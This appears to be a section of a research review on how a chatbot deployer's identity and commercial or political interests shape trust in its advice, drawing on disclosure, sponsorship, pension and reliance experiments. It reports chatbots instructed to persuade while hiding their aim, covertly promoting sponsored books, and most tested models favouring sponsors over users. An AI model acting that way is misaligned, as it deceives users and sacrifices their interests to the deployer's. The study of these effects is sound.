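In the last section's experiment, warning people that ChatGPT leaned against their party cut its influence by about a quarter. A deployer's profits are another reason to expect biased advice, but this is a separate question from who the deployer is. A competent insurer may still set up its chatbot to recommend its own policies, and a ministry may do the same to promote its own programme.

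Incompetence and self-interest call for different corrections. Suppose that

advice = best answer + bias + error

When a deployer profits from a particular answer, people can often guess which way its AI's advice is biased. They should then discount advice that favours the deployer, but not advice that goes against its interest. For example, people have no commercial reason to doubt an insurer's chatbot when it recommends a rival's policy. If the deployer is incompetent, however, the errors are large and unpredictable, so people should give all of the advice less weight.

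### Conflicts of interest among human advisors

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people generally discount biased advice from human advisors too little, even when they know about the advisor's conflict of interest. Disclosing the conflict can also lead advisors to give more biased advice.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. The 147 participants were students. Advisors examined six jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators read the suggestion for each jar, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and made their own estimate. Estimators always earned more for accuracy. Some advisors earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was too high.

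| Average | Shared interest | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisors with an undisclosed conflict of interest gave suggestions $3.68 higher than advisors who shared the estimator's interest, and estimates were $2.60 higher, or 71% of that difference. When the conflict was disclosed, suggestions were $7.68 higher than those of the advisors with shared interests, and estimates were $3.93 higher, or 51%. Estimators therefore seem to have discounted the advice more after disclosure, though this could be chance. Their errors still grew because the advice was so much more inflated.

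Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons why advisors might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisors may expect people to discount the advice and inflate it to compensate, or they may feel less guilty because they have given fair warning.

The coin jars were an imperfect test because people without a conflict tended to underestimate their value. Inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth by accident, so discounting it could make an estimate worse. Cain ran another experiment with house prices, which participants could judge better. Advisors with a conflict suggested $236,137 on average when they did not disclose it and $255,394 when they did, compared with about $204,000 for advisors without one.

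An AI system feels no guilt that disclosure could relieve, and a label on the screen need not change its output. The company that writes its instructions could still exaggerate to offset the discount it expects users to apply, though competition might restrain it. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars to study advisors with reputations to protect, and they suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients.

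Another of Cain's experiments is closer to the AI case, because the advice stayed the same regardless of the warning. In it, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a number that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the number came from someone trying to get an artificially high answer, and others that it came from someone trying to get a low one. The numbers strongly influenced the students' estimates, and the warnings made no detectable difference.

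Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in lab experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying.

### A notice that the chatbot has instructions to persuade

The best test of disclosure with an AI system concerns political persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They instructed the chatbot to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, without disclosing its goal of persuading people.

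One group saw no label. Another saw an "AI-generated" label, based on the European Commission's design, before and during the conversation. A third saw the same label with the notice "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The notice also stated the position the chatbot would defend, quoted its instructions, and disclosed that the chatbot would conceal its aim.

| What participants saw | Participants | Average rise in support for the policy (0 to 100) |
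|---|---|---|
| No label | 509 | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 494 | 13.1 |
| "AI-generated" label and notice of persuasion | 497 | 6.3 |

The notice reduced persuasion by about half compared with the label alone, a drop of 6.8 points (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies and showed no sign of depending on whether people already supported the policy.

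The "AI-generated" label made almost no difference, and the data ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, so inattention does not explain the result. But at least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, so the label gave them no new information. Almost 30% of the people who saw no label mistakenly remembered seeing one.

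The notice also made people argue back more in their heads. They rated the chatbot as more manipulative and about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, though they were not detectably angrier. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, by about a third of a point each on seven-point scales. People can therefore hold an organisation responsible for its chatbot's behaviour even when they know nothing else about the organisation.

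Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the notice as a whole, so most of its effect could come from one part. Learning that a chatbot will hide its aim may make people warier than learning that it has one. The notice is also close to the unusually clear disclosure that Cain and Banker describe, and it tells people much more than a bank's disclosure that "we may receive commission". Participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, whereas in real life some would have closed the chat after reading the notice.

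### Sponsored recommendations

Deployers already have a financial reason to steer chatbot advice. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and they reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle sponsorship and found that most put the company's interest ahead of the user's in many situations. In 83% of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much.

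In a survey of 48 people reported in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 64.6% called advertisements in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable. But people who disapprove of the advertisements may still follow sponsored advice.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. A random fifth of the books on display were sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had promoted. The last column shows the average share of these answers that were correct, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

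| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

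Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias. Covert promotion was harder to spot but less effective, raising the share who chose a sponsored book by about 14 percentage points over the neutral chatbot, compared with 34 for open promotion.

The share was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference could be due to chance. The 95% interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from a reduction of about 12.5 points to an increase of about 1. The labels may have removed a third of the chatbot's added influence or none of it. The comparison is also slightly weaker because the group with labels took part about two weeks after the group without them.

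Salvi and colleagues suggest that people read the labels without recognising the chatbot's arguments as persuasion. The notice in the political experiment explicitly identified the arguments as persuasion, which may be why it worked better. The stakes also differed. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably about as good as the others, and people had little reason to resist. People might resist more if the chatbot were promoting an expensive pension plan.

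The coin-jar advisors exaggerated more after disclosure, but the labels hardly changed how the chatbots promoted books, though a chatbot occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. In all the persuasive conversations, much of the promotion consisted of running down the alternatives. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had added caveats about the others or described them briefly and flatly. A "Sponsored" label next to one book does not reveal that the chatbot is treating the others this way. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) argues more generally that users cannot discount influence they don't perceive.

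People may be swayed even when they notice the influence. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), a GPT-4 shopping assistant steered people toward one of two products in an imaginary purchase. About 61% noticed, far more than in the book experiment, perhaps because a bias is easier to see when there are only two options. Reversing the direction of the steering would have changed the choices of about 36% of participants. The effect was weaker, but still present, among those who noticed.

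Users can sometimes get better advice without detecting any bias. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that the most effective user prompt it tested cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47, averaged over ten open-source models. Most people would need a reason to be suspicious before trying such a prompt.

### Does the distrust stay with the sponsored advice?

Disclosing a commercial interest can lower trust in a chatbot more clearly than it changes what people choose. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones. People rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without any. When the advertisements were labelled, people found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive, even though about half did not notice any advertisements. These trust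 ratings were for the chatbot as a whole, so the distrust may have extended to unsponsored answers.

The effect of learning about manipulation afterwards is similarly hard to interpret. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people's intention to rely on a chatbot's advice fell by 0.61 points once they learned that it had been manipulative. Among those who had used an interface designed to expose manipulative tactics, it fell by 0.42 points, from a lower starting point. These intentions concerned advice from a manipulative chatbot, so they don't show whether people would also discount honest advice from the same deployer.

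Salvi and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour by offering participants a dollar instead of their chosen book, both before and after revealing which books were sponsored. About a third initially kept the book. After the reveal, this share fell by about 5 percentage points for the three persuasive chatbots, 3.2 for the neutral one and 1.2 for the search engine, though the last drop could be due to chance. The drop was just as large when people had seen sponsorship labels all along. But these averages include people who had chosen unsponsored books, so they don't show whether only sponsored books lost their appeal.

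The fact-checking experiment in the previous section found selective discounting only for some true headlines, and the chatbots' bias was political rather than financial.

### Pension advice from four kinds of provider

Lourenço, Dellaert and Donkers (2020), in *Whose Algorithm Says So*, came closer to varying the deployer's financial interest. In their study, 1,649 Dutch workers used the same online tool, which suggested a cautious, neutral or riskier investment profile for their pension. The researchers randomly presented the tool as coming from an insurer, a pension fund, a commercial comparison site or a government-sponsored one. Insurers and commercial sites seek a profit, and insurers and pension funds offer their own pension products.

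The approximate differences below come from the published correlations and standard deviations, assuming groups of equal size.

| Kind of provider | Trust (1 to 7) | Perceived expertise (1 to 7) | Stated likelihood of following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit instead of not-for-profit | −0.75 | −0.26 | −3.4 percentage points |
| Offers its own products instead of only advising | +0.09 | +0.56 | +2.2 percentage points, possibly chance |

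A profit motive lowered trust by about half a standard deviation but lowered the likelihood of following the advice by only about a seventh of a standard deviation. As with the sheriff and the FBI, the organisation's name affected trust much more than it affected what people said they would accept.

Providers that offer their own products have the clearest reason to steer customers, yet people were no less willing to follow their advice. Lourenço and colleagues report that people trusted these providers less, but only after adjusting for the providers' greater perceived expertise. Without the adjustment, trust barely differed. People may have reasoned that a company knows its own products best, or they may not have thought about the conflict of interest, because nobody mentioned it.

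The four names also suggest more than a financial interest. A Dutch pension fund, for example, has a duty to act for its members. The researchers analysed data from only about a quarter of the 6,473 people who began the study, and these people may have been unusually patient or interested in pensions. The study did not include a bank or a technology company, and it recorded what people said they would do with their pensions rather than what they did.

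### When the source label is wrong

A deployer that profits from its advice may also be tempted to disguise the source. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) tested the effect of wrong labels. They showed 285 American adults advice written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online forum. The facts, figures and recommendations were the same in each style. Some participants saw correct labels, some saw none and some saw wrong ones.

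People rated the expert-style advice above the AI-style advice on nine of ten measures overall and on eight of ten when there were no labels, so much of the preference for experts came from how the advice was written. Labelling AI-style advice as human raised its ratings for overall quality and for fit with the situation by 0.42 standard deviations each. But correctly labelling it as AI raised the rating for fit by almost as much (0.40), so only the gain in quality seems specific to the human label.

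Kapadia and colleagues report that the wrong label made the advice look better but produced no comparable gain in people's intention to trust or rely on it. The experiment also did not test the effect of the deployer's interest, since participants did not learn who ran the AI assistant or whether anyone earned money from the recommendation.

### The missing comparison

There is little direct evidence on whether a deployer's profit motive makes people discount its AI's advice. The political experiment disclosed an intention to persuade rather than a profit motive, the book experiment never varied who ran the chatbot, and the pension experiment varied the provider without stating what it stood to gain. *LLMAdBench* (2026) likewise notes that researchers have done comparatively little systematic evaluation of the effects of disclosing advertisements in chatbot answers.

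The missing experiment would keep the deployer, the AI and the advice the same, and vary only whether the deployer gains from a particular answer. Suppose a comparison site's chatbot recommends moving savings into fund A or fund B. Some participants read that the site earns commission from fund A, and others read that it earns nothing from either. The weight of advice might come out like this:

| Recommended fund | No commission | Commission from fund A |
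|---|---|---|
| Fund A | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Fund B | 0.50 | 0.45 |

In this invented example, the commission lowers the weight people give the advice by 0.20 when the advice serves the site's interest and by 0.05 when it does not. The difference of 0.15 is the selective discount. If both weights fell to 0.30, the commission would be making people distrust the site in general, and they would discount good advice as well as bad.

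Existing products could provide a more realistic test. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) analyses chatbot companies that offer plans with and without advertisements, so the same company has a different interest in each plan. Researchers would have to use the same model in both plans and assign people to them at random, because people who pay to avoid advertisements may already be more suspicious of advertising.

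## Is reliance based on the deployer well calibrated?

People may be right to follow a hospital's chatbot more closely than an insurer's, depending on whether the hospital's chatbot gives them better advice. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is for the task and the user at hand. A person over-relies on a system when she accepts wrong advice and under-relies when she rejects correct advice.

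In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments that measured such errors and argue that trust ratings are no substitute for measuring them. Someone may rate a system highly just because it tends to agree with her. A further gap is that none of the experiments on deployers and developers checked whether the organisations people trust more really offer better systems. Some used the same AI under every label, as in the debates with a supposedly American or Chinese chatbot, and others used no working AI at all.

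### When the deployer's name is good evidence

A deployer's name is useful evidence if it predicts something the user cares about and can't easily check. Accuracy is one example, since a careful hospital can choose a better product and test it on its own patients. But hospitals that buy the same model get many of the same faults.

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave randomly chosen patients at a Chinese hospital access to a chatbot before their outpatient visits. The chatbot routinely cautioned against medication, especially antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without such caveats. The researchers think this is consistent with how developers train models to avoid liability. If so, patients could expect the same tendency at any hospital that used the model, and knowing which hospital it was would not help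 them predict it. The tendency doesn't necessarily make the advice worse, since caution about antibiotics is often medically appropriate.

The deployer's name may also predict whether the deployer has a reason to steer people toward one answer. How carefully the deployer handles personal data matters too, but it should affect what a patient types into the chatbot more than whether she believes the reply.

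Redress, the chance of having a mistake put right, changes how much an error harms the user rather than how likely it is. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though correct information appeared elsewhere on its website.

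Suppose two companies' chatbots are each wrong 15% of the time, and a wrong answer costs a customer £100. Customers lose an average of £15 per answer if the company refunds nothing, but £6 if it refunds £60 of each loss. They can reasonably rely more on the company that gives refunds, even though its chatbot is no more accurate.

### What misplaced trust costs

A simple example shows how much a misleading name could matter. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time on her own, and deployers A and B run the same model, which is right 85% of the time. Assume also that she follows right advice no more often than wrong advice. Then

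share correct = f × a + (1 − f) × u

where f is the share of cases in which she follows the advice, a is the accuracy of the advice and u is her own accuracy. If she trusts A and follows it in 80% of cases, she is right 82% of the time. If she follows B in only 50% of cases, she is right 77.5% of the time, so B's name costs her 4.5 percentage points. She under-relies on both deployers, because following either one every time would make her right in 85% of cases.

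Now suppose B steers a fifth of its advice toward answers that benefit B, and all of the steered advice is wrong. The accuracy of B's advice falls to 0.8 × 85%, or 68%, which is below the user's own, so distrust is warranted.

| What the user does | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Follows A in 80% of cases | 82% |
| Follows B in 50% of cases, if B does not steer | 77.5% |
| Follows B in 50% of cases, if B steers | 69% |
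| Ignores both | 70% |
| Follows B except where it steers | 82% |

A user who merely suspects B of some steering isn't justified in ignoring all its advice. If B steered a tenth of its advice, it would still be right 76.5% of the time, and it becomes less accurate than the user only when it steers more than about 18%. She also does much better if she can tell where B has something to gain. If B steers a fifth of its advice and she ignores only that fifth, she does as well in the other 80% of cases as someone who follows an honest deployer.

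In the example, all errors count equally. But a chatbot that dismisses a heart attack does far more harm than one that sends a healthy patient to the doctor, so users may sensibly distrust a deployer whose chatbot makes rare but dangerous mistakes.

### Following more advice without judging it better

People follow right advice somewhat more often than wrong advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict agreed with it about 68% of the time when it was right and 56% of the time when it was wrong. Part of this difference probably comes from their own knowledge of cars, since someone who ignored the AI but was usually right would also agree with right advice more often. These participants' final answers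 were correct 62% of the time, so they would have done better by always following the AI.

Other participants could also see what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and the specifications alone. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not these two assessments agreed, but participants followed the advice more when they could see that the assessments agreed. Across all the cars, showing the separate assessments raised participants' agreement with right advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, and with wrong advice from about 58% to 64%.

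A deployer's name could plausibly have the same effect, making people follow more of the AI's advice without helping them notice mistakes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the losses caused by following advice too often or too rarely from those caused by failing to tell good advice from bad.

In the worked example, a user who always follows the model is right 85% of the time. If she could follow it only when it was right and otherwise use her own judgment, she would be right 95.5% of the time, assuming the questions the model gets wrong are no harder for her than the others. Trusting the deployer more can bring her accuracy closer to 85%, but not above it unless the deployer's name also helps her guess which answers are wrong, as it might if she knows what the deployer sells.

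An undeserved reputation can therefore improve decisions, so long as the AI is more accurate than its users. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, explain that trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A's users get good results, but if they trust A only for its name, their trust is unwarranted in this sense. The difference matters if A switches to a cheaper model that is right 60% of the time. Users who kept following it in 80% of cases would be right only 62% of the time, worse than if they had never used it.

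### When deployers allow for distrust

Deployers can also change their advice because they expect people to discount it. In a model by Liu and Sinchaisri, an adviser chooses the recommendation that will bring the user's final decision closest to the adviser's target. If the user has no other source of advice, the best recommendation is

advice = first estimate + (target − first estimate) ÷ weight of advice

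Suppose the right answer is 60, the user's first estimate is 40, and two deployers each want the user to reach 60. A deployer whose advice gets a weight of 0.8 should recommend 65, while one whose advice gets a weight of 0.5 should recommend 80. Both succeed, but the less trusted deployer's advice is much less accurate, so anyone who checked its record would conclude that it deserved the distrust. A user who gave it a second chance and followed its advice completely would end up at 80.

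Liu and Sinchaisri tested a related tactic in their forecasting game. When a personal assistant's forecast was wrong, the city's system gave a forecast that was wrong by the same amount in the opposite direction. Participants' final forecasts were off by 24.9 on average, compared with 30.3 when the city's system gave ordinary advice, but the difference could be due to chance. A hospital chatbot usually has no information about what the patient thought beforehand, so a hospital would find it harder to exaggerate by the right amount.

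### One government's failure and another's algorithm

News about deployers' mistakes could teach people which deployers deserve trust, but people seem to apply it too widely. Longoni, Cian and Kyung's *Algorithmic Transference* (2023) found in 13 studies with 3,724 participants that people generalise the failure of one government's AI to other AI systems more than they generalise one official's failure to other officials.

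In one study, participants read about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had fallen from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or a person in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. The averages were 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. In another study, people who worked or had trained in technology showed a similar gap.

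Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to a belief that all algorithms are much alike. Three of their studies added a comparison relevant to this explanation.

| Added comparison | Another algorithm | Another person | Added comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another algorithm, when states use different contractors | 5.28 | 4.39 | 4.64 |
| Another algorithm that assists a human decision-maker | 5.39 | 4.60 | 4.30 |
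| Another brand, after one brand's failure | 5.14 | 4.46 | 4.21 |

The gap between algorithms and people largely disappeared when participants read that states used different contractors, or that a person would make the final decision. Participants also generalised failures less from one brand to another than from one algorithm to another, so people can distinguish between organisations when a story blames an organisation. No group read about both a named brand and its algorithm, although the news reports many real failures that way.

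Because every participant in these studies read about a failure, the higher ratings for algorithms could partly reflect what people already thought of algorithms. The result for different contractors is evidence against this, because a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted despite the extra information. But participants also read that the algorithms "share very few similarities", which made the expected answer almost obvious.

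The effect could harm people who need public services. Some parents read about an algorithm's mistakes in calculating family benefits in Michigan, while others read about a person's mistakes. Each group then imagined their own state using the same method, an algorithm or a person, to calculate those benefits. Parents in the algorithm group said they would be less likely to apply, by about one point on a seven-point scale. These were stated intentions, and the studies did not measure whether people followed an AI's advice.

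These results suggest that one agency's failure may hurt a careful agency a good deal, though it would do little harm if people judged each deployer by its own record. Whether people are wrong to generalise depends on what caused the failure. Longoni and colleagues think government systems are unlikely to resemble each other, because agencies build their own or hire different contractors. Hospital chatbots may have much more in common. Hartford and Atlantic both use K Health's PatientGPT, so if the software invented a symptom at Hartford, Atlantic's patients would have good reason to worry. They would have no such reason if Hartford had just given the software the wrong clinic hours.

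*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) found a similar pattern in moral judgments. Participants read about an assistant that deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind at work. When the assistant was an AI, they judged AIs in general more harshly, but when it was human, their view of humans in general did not change. In a separate experiment, participants were asked only about other chatbot assistants or other personal assistants, and they judged both groups more harshly to about the same degree. The double standard may therefore depend partly on how large a group people have in mind.

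### Advice that fits a stereotype

Even people who trust a deployer to the right degree may follow its advice in the wrong cases. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Dutch participants acted as school-board members who had to dismiss one of three teachers. Each teacher had a written evaluation and a numerical score attributed to either an algorithm or human consultants. Participants read that the scores predicted performance with 95% accuracy, but the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation.

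In two experiments with members of the public, only 11.1% of participants followed the score when it came from the algorithm and 10.5% when it came from the consultants, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If participants had believed the stated accuracy, many more should probably have followed the score.

In the second experiment, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname in some versions and a typical Dutch surname in others. Participants followed the score in 12.3% of cases when the surname was Moroccan and 8.6% when it was Dutch. The score's supposed accuracy was the same in both, so the surname should have made no difference.

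The evidence is fairly weak, because the result is statistically significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04). Most of the difference came from participants who read that consultants had produced the score (12.9% against 6.2%). Among those who read that an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected an algorithm's apparent neutrality to make people more willing to act on prejudice, but the results do not support this.

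The pattern reversed in a third experiment, run with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. They followed the score in 5.0% of cases when the teacher had a Moroccan surname and in 8.3% when she had a Dutch one. They also followed advice from the algorithm less often than advice from the consultants (4.8% against 8.6%). This second gap was smaller, and could have been chance, among civil servants who had not known that public organisations used algorithms.

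Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination and algorithmic bias. It may also have lowered their reliance on an unrelated algorithm, as Longoni and colleagues would predict. But there was no earlier survey of civil servants for comparison, so the scandal's effect is uncertain. The same invented organisation supplied the score in every version, so the experiments can't show whether a more trusted organisation would have made people more or less selective in using the advice.

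### Checking what an organisation's chatbot says

Users can limit the damage from misplaced trust by checking a chatbot's answers. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research relevant to AI advisers that organisations offer to customers, patients or citizens. They distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). A patient may doubt an answer and still act on it, or check it and miss a mistake.

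All 18 studies in the review's main table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of organisations' own AI advisers. They suggest that an organisation's branding may make it harder for users to calibrate their trust, but say this is understudied.

General warnings seem to do little. In one experiment, medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as readily with a warning that it can make mistakes as without one. In another, with 400 participants, a disclaimer and two other interventions sometimes reduced over-reliance but generally did not help people rely on the AI at the right times. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising, and helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. An organisation may also undermine its disclaimer by advertising the chatbot as reliable.

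Good test results can also encourage misplaced trust. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which 1,298 people used AI models to work through medical scenarios. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their ordinary resources. A patient who based her trust on the model's own score would therefore trust it far too much, even though the score was accurate. A hospital that wants its name to be good evidence that its chatbot is reliable would have to test how well patients do with the chatbot, not only how well it does alone.

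The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies behavioural research to public policy, ran such a test in November 2023. BIT's *AI chatbots in public services* (2023) reports that about 5,000 UK adults used pages from government and National Health Service websites to answer questions about a rent increase and a child's constipation. Some had only the pages, and the rest also had one of four chatbots, which used an OpenAI model and drew on the same pages.

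| | No chatbot | Chatbot available |
|---|---|---|
| Supported government use of AI for such problems | 63% | 72% to 77% |
| Considered AI trustworthy | 46% | 53% to 59% |
| Considered the information trustworthy | 92% | 89% to 92% |

In a separate article, BIT reports trust in AI at 56% without a chatbot and 63% with one. Both sets of figures show an increase, and BIT reports that trust was higher whether or not people had used the chatbot. Telling people about AI's limitations at the start of the conversation made no difference to their trust in it.

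People with access to a chatbot nevertheless answered slightly fewer questions correctly. BIT checked the conversations and found no inaccurate answers from the chatbot, so it suggests the chatbot distracted people from a short and clear page. Only about 40% of those who could use a chatbot sent it a message. Those who did were more accurate than those who did not, but they may have been more engaged with the task.

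Access to the chatbots therefore made people more favourable to AI without helping them perform better. This is a reason to doubt that people's acceptance of AI matches how useful it is, though the trust question was about AI in general and the chatbots' answers were accurate. BIT suggests that people's trust in government websites may have carried over to the chatbots. It could not test this because every chatbot appeared on a government page. The same chatbots might have increased trust just as much on a company's website.

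### Varying the name and the quality separately

An experiment could measure how much people rely on a deployer's name when they have better evidence. Participants would answer questions with known answers, such as whether a set of symptoms needs urgent care, before and after seeing a chatbot's advice. The researchers would randomly vary whether a hospital or an insurer supposedly ran the chatbot and, independently, whether its advice was right 85% or 68% of the time. Some participants would see the correct answer after each question, so they could learn how often the advice was right.

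The invented figures below show how often two kinds of participants might follow the advice.

| Advice | Participants who respond to quality | Participants who respond to the name |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, 85% right | 80% | 80% |
| Insurer, 85% right | 80% | 50% |
| Hospital, 68% right | 30% | 80% |
| Insurer, 68% right | 30% | 50% |

If participants are right 70% of the time on their own, those who respond to quality would end up only about 1.5 percentage points more accurate on average. Researchers could easily miss this difference if they recorded only final accuracy, so they should also record how often participants follow right and wrong advice. They could measure scepticism by asking participants how likely each answer is to be wrong, and verification by checking whether they open a link to a reliable source.

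The experiment by Mishra and colleagues had 60 people per group, each making 16 decisions, and could reliably detect a difference of about 5.9 points in accuracy between two groups. Detecting the 4.5-point drop that B's name caused in the worked example would take about 105 people per group, if participants varied to a similar degree.

The results would still not show whether people's initial trust was reasonable. If hospitals generally offer more accurate chatbots than insurers, participants are right to expect this before they see any evidence, even in an experiment where the deployer's name is unrelated to accuracy. Researchers would also need to test real chatbots from both kinds of deployer on the same questions, with ordinary people using them. If hospitals' chatbots were no more accurate, the extra trust in their accuracy would be mistaken, though stronger privacy or redress might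 still justify choosing them.

Both tests require questions with right answers. Benk and Sokol argue that researchers often apply the idea of calibrated trust to decisions that have no right answer. A patient deciding whether an operation is worth the risk may be unsure what she wants, and talking to a chatbot may change her mind. Researchers then have no fixed standard for judging whether she relied on the advice too much. She also can't learn from a record of correct answers whether to trust the deployer, so she has more reason to consider what the deployer wants her to choose.

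## Does public acceptance make a deployer's use of AI legitimate?

A deployer may have no right to use AI to make decisions about people, even if the AI gives reliable advice. Whether it has that right is a question of legitimacy, which can mean two things. An institution has perceived legitimacy to the extent that people believe it is entitled to decide in the way it does, and normative legitimacy if it really is entitled to, whatever people believe. Surveys can measure only perceived legitimacy. If 80% of residents approve of a city using AI to choose which families to investigate for neglect, the city has high perceived legitimacy, but it may still have no right to use AI this way.

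Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that researchers who study automated decisions often confuse public acceptance with legitimacy. They don't want to abandon research on public beliefs, but they think it has crowded out the question of what would entitle anyone to exercise power through such decisions.

### Authority, procedure and results

Both kinds of legitimacy can rest on who authorised a system, how it decides, and how good its results are. Political scientists call these grounds input, throughput and output.

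| Question | Perceived legitimacy | Normative legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the system? | Do people think the deployer has the right to use it? | Did someone entitled to grant that power do so? |
| How does it decide? | Do people think the procedure is fair? | Can those affected learn the reasons and correct errors? |
| How good are its results? | Do people think it works? | Are its decisions accurate, and do they serve a proper purpose? |

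*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) used this division in an experiment on perceived legitimacy. It compared decisions by EU politicians, by an algorithm, and by politicians choosing among an algorithm's suggestions. It concluded that people saw demanding uses of algorithms in EU policy-making as illegitimate.

Stone and Mittelstadt think that only the first question is strictly about legitimacy. Being far better than a friend at managing money doesn't entitle someone to take over the friend's savings. Likewise, a tax office cannot gain a new power by buying accurate software. Other philosophers think power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that good results can sometimes justify the use of illegitimate power, as when apartheid South Africa enforced its laws against murder, but they think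 the objection to who holds that power still stands.

Stone and Mittelstadt don't claim that every use of AI needs fresh authorisation. An insurer already authorised to set premiums can probably use software to do it. The problem arises when AI changes a power or gives part of it to someone new. COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, gave its developer influence over who stays in jail before trial. They have a similar worry about GOV.UK Chat, a trial chatbot for British government websites. It runs on ChatGPT, which gives OpenAI some control over how people reach public services. People who approve of such a chatbot because they trust the government may not have considered the developer.

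### Why acceptance matters

Governments can force people to comply, which is hard to reconcile with people's freedom unless they have in some sense agreed to it. Individual consent is the most obvious form of agreement, but it must be informed and voluntary. A defendant cannot choose a court that doesn't use risk scores, and poor people generally have fewer alternatives to services that use AI. Stone and Mittelstadt therefore think consent can make only low-stakes uses legitimate.

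Stone and Mittelstadt also consider public reason, the idea that power is legitimate if it follows basic principles that no reasonable person would reject. Such principles may rule out denying someone a vote, but they don't determine how many harmless defendants a court may detain to prevent one crime. Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over the decision. If most citizens have opposed a public agency's AI for years, the agency can't easily claim that they authorised it, even though an opinion poll is not a vote.

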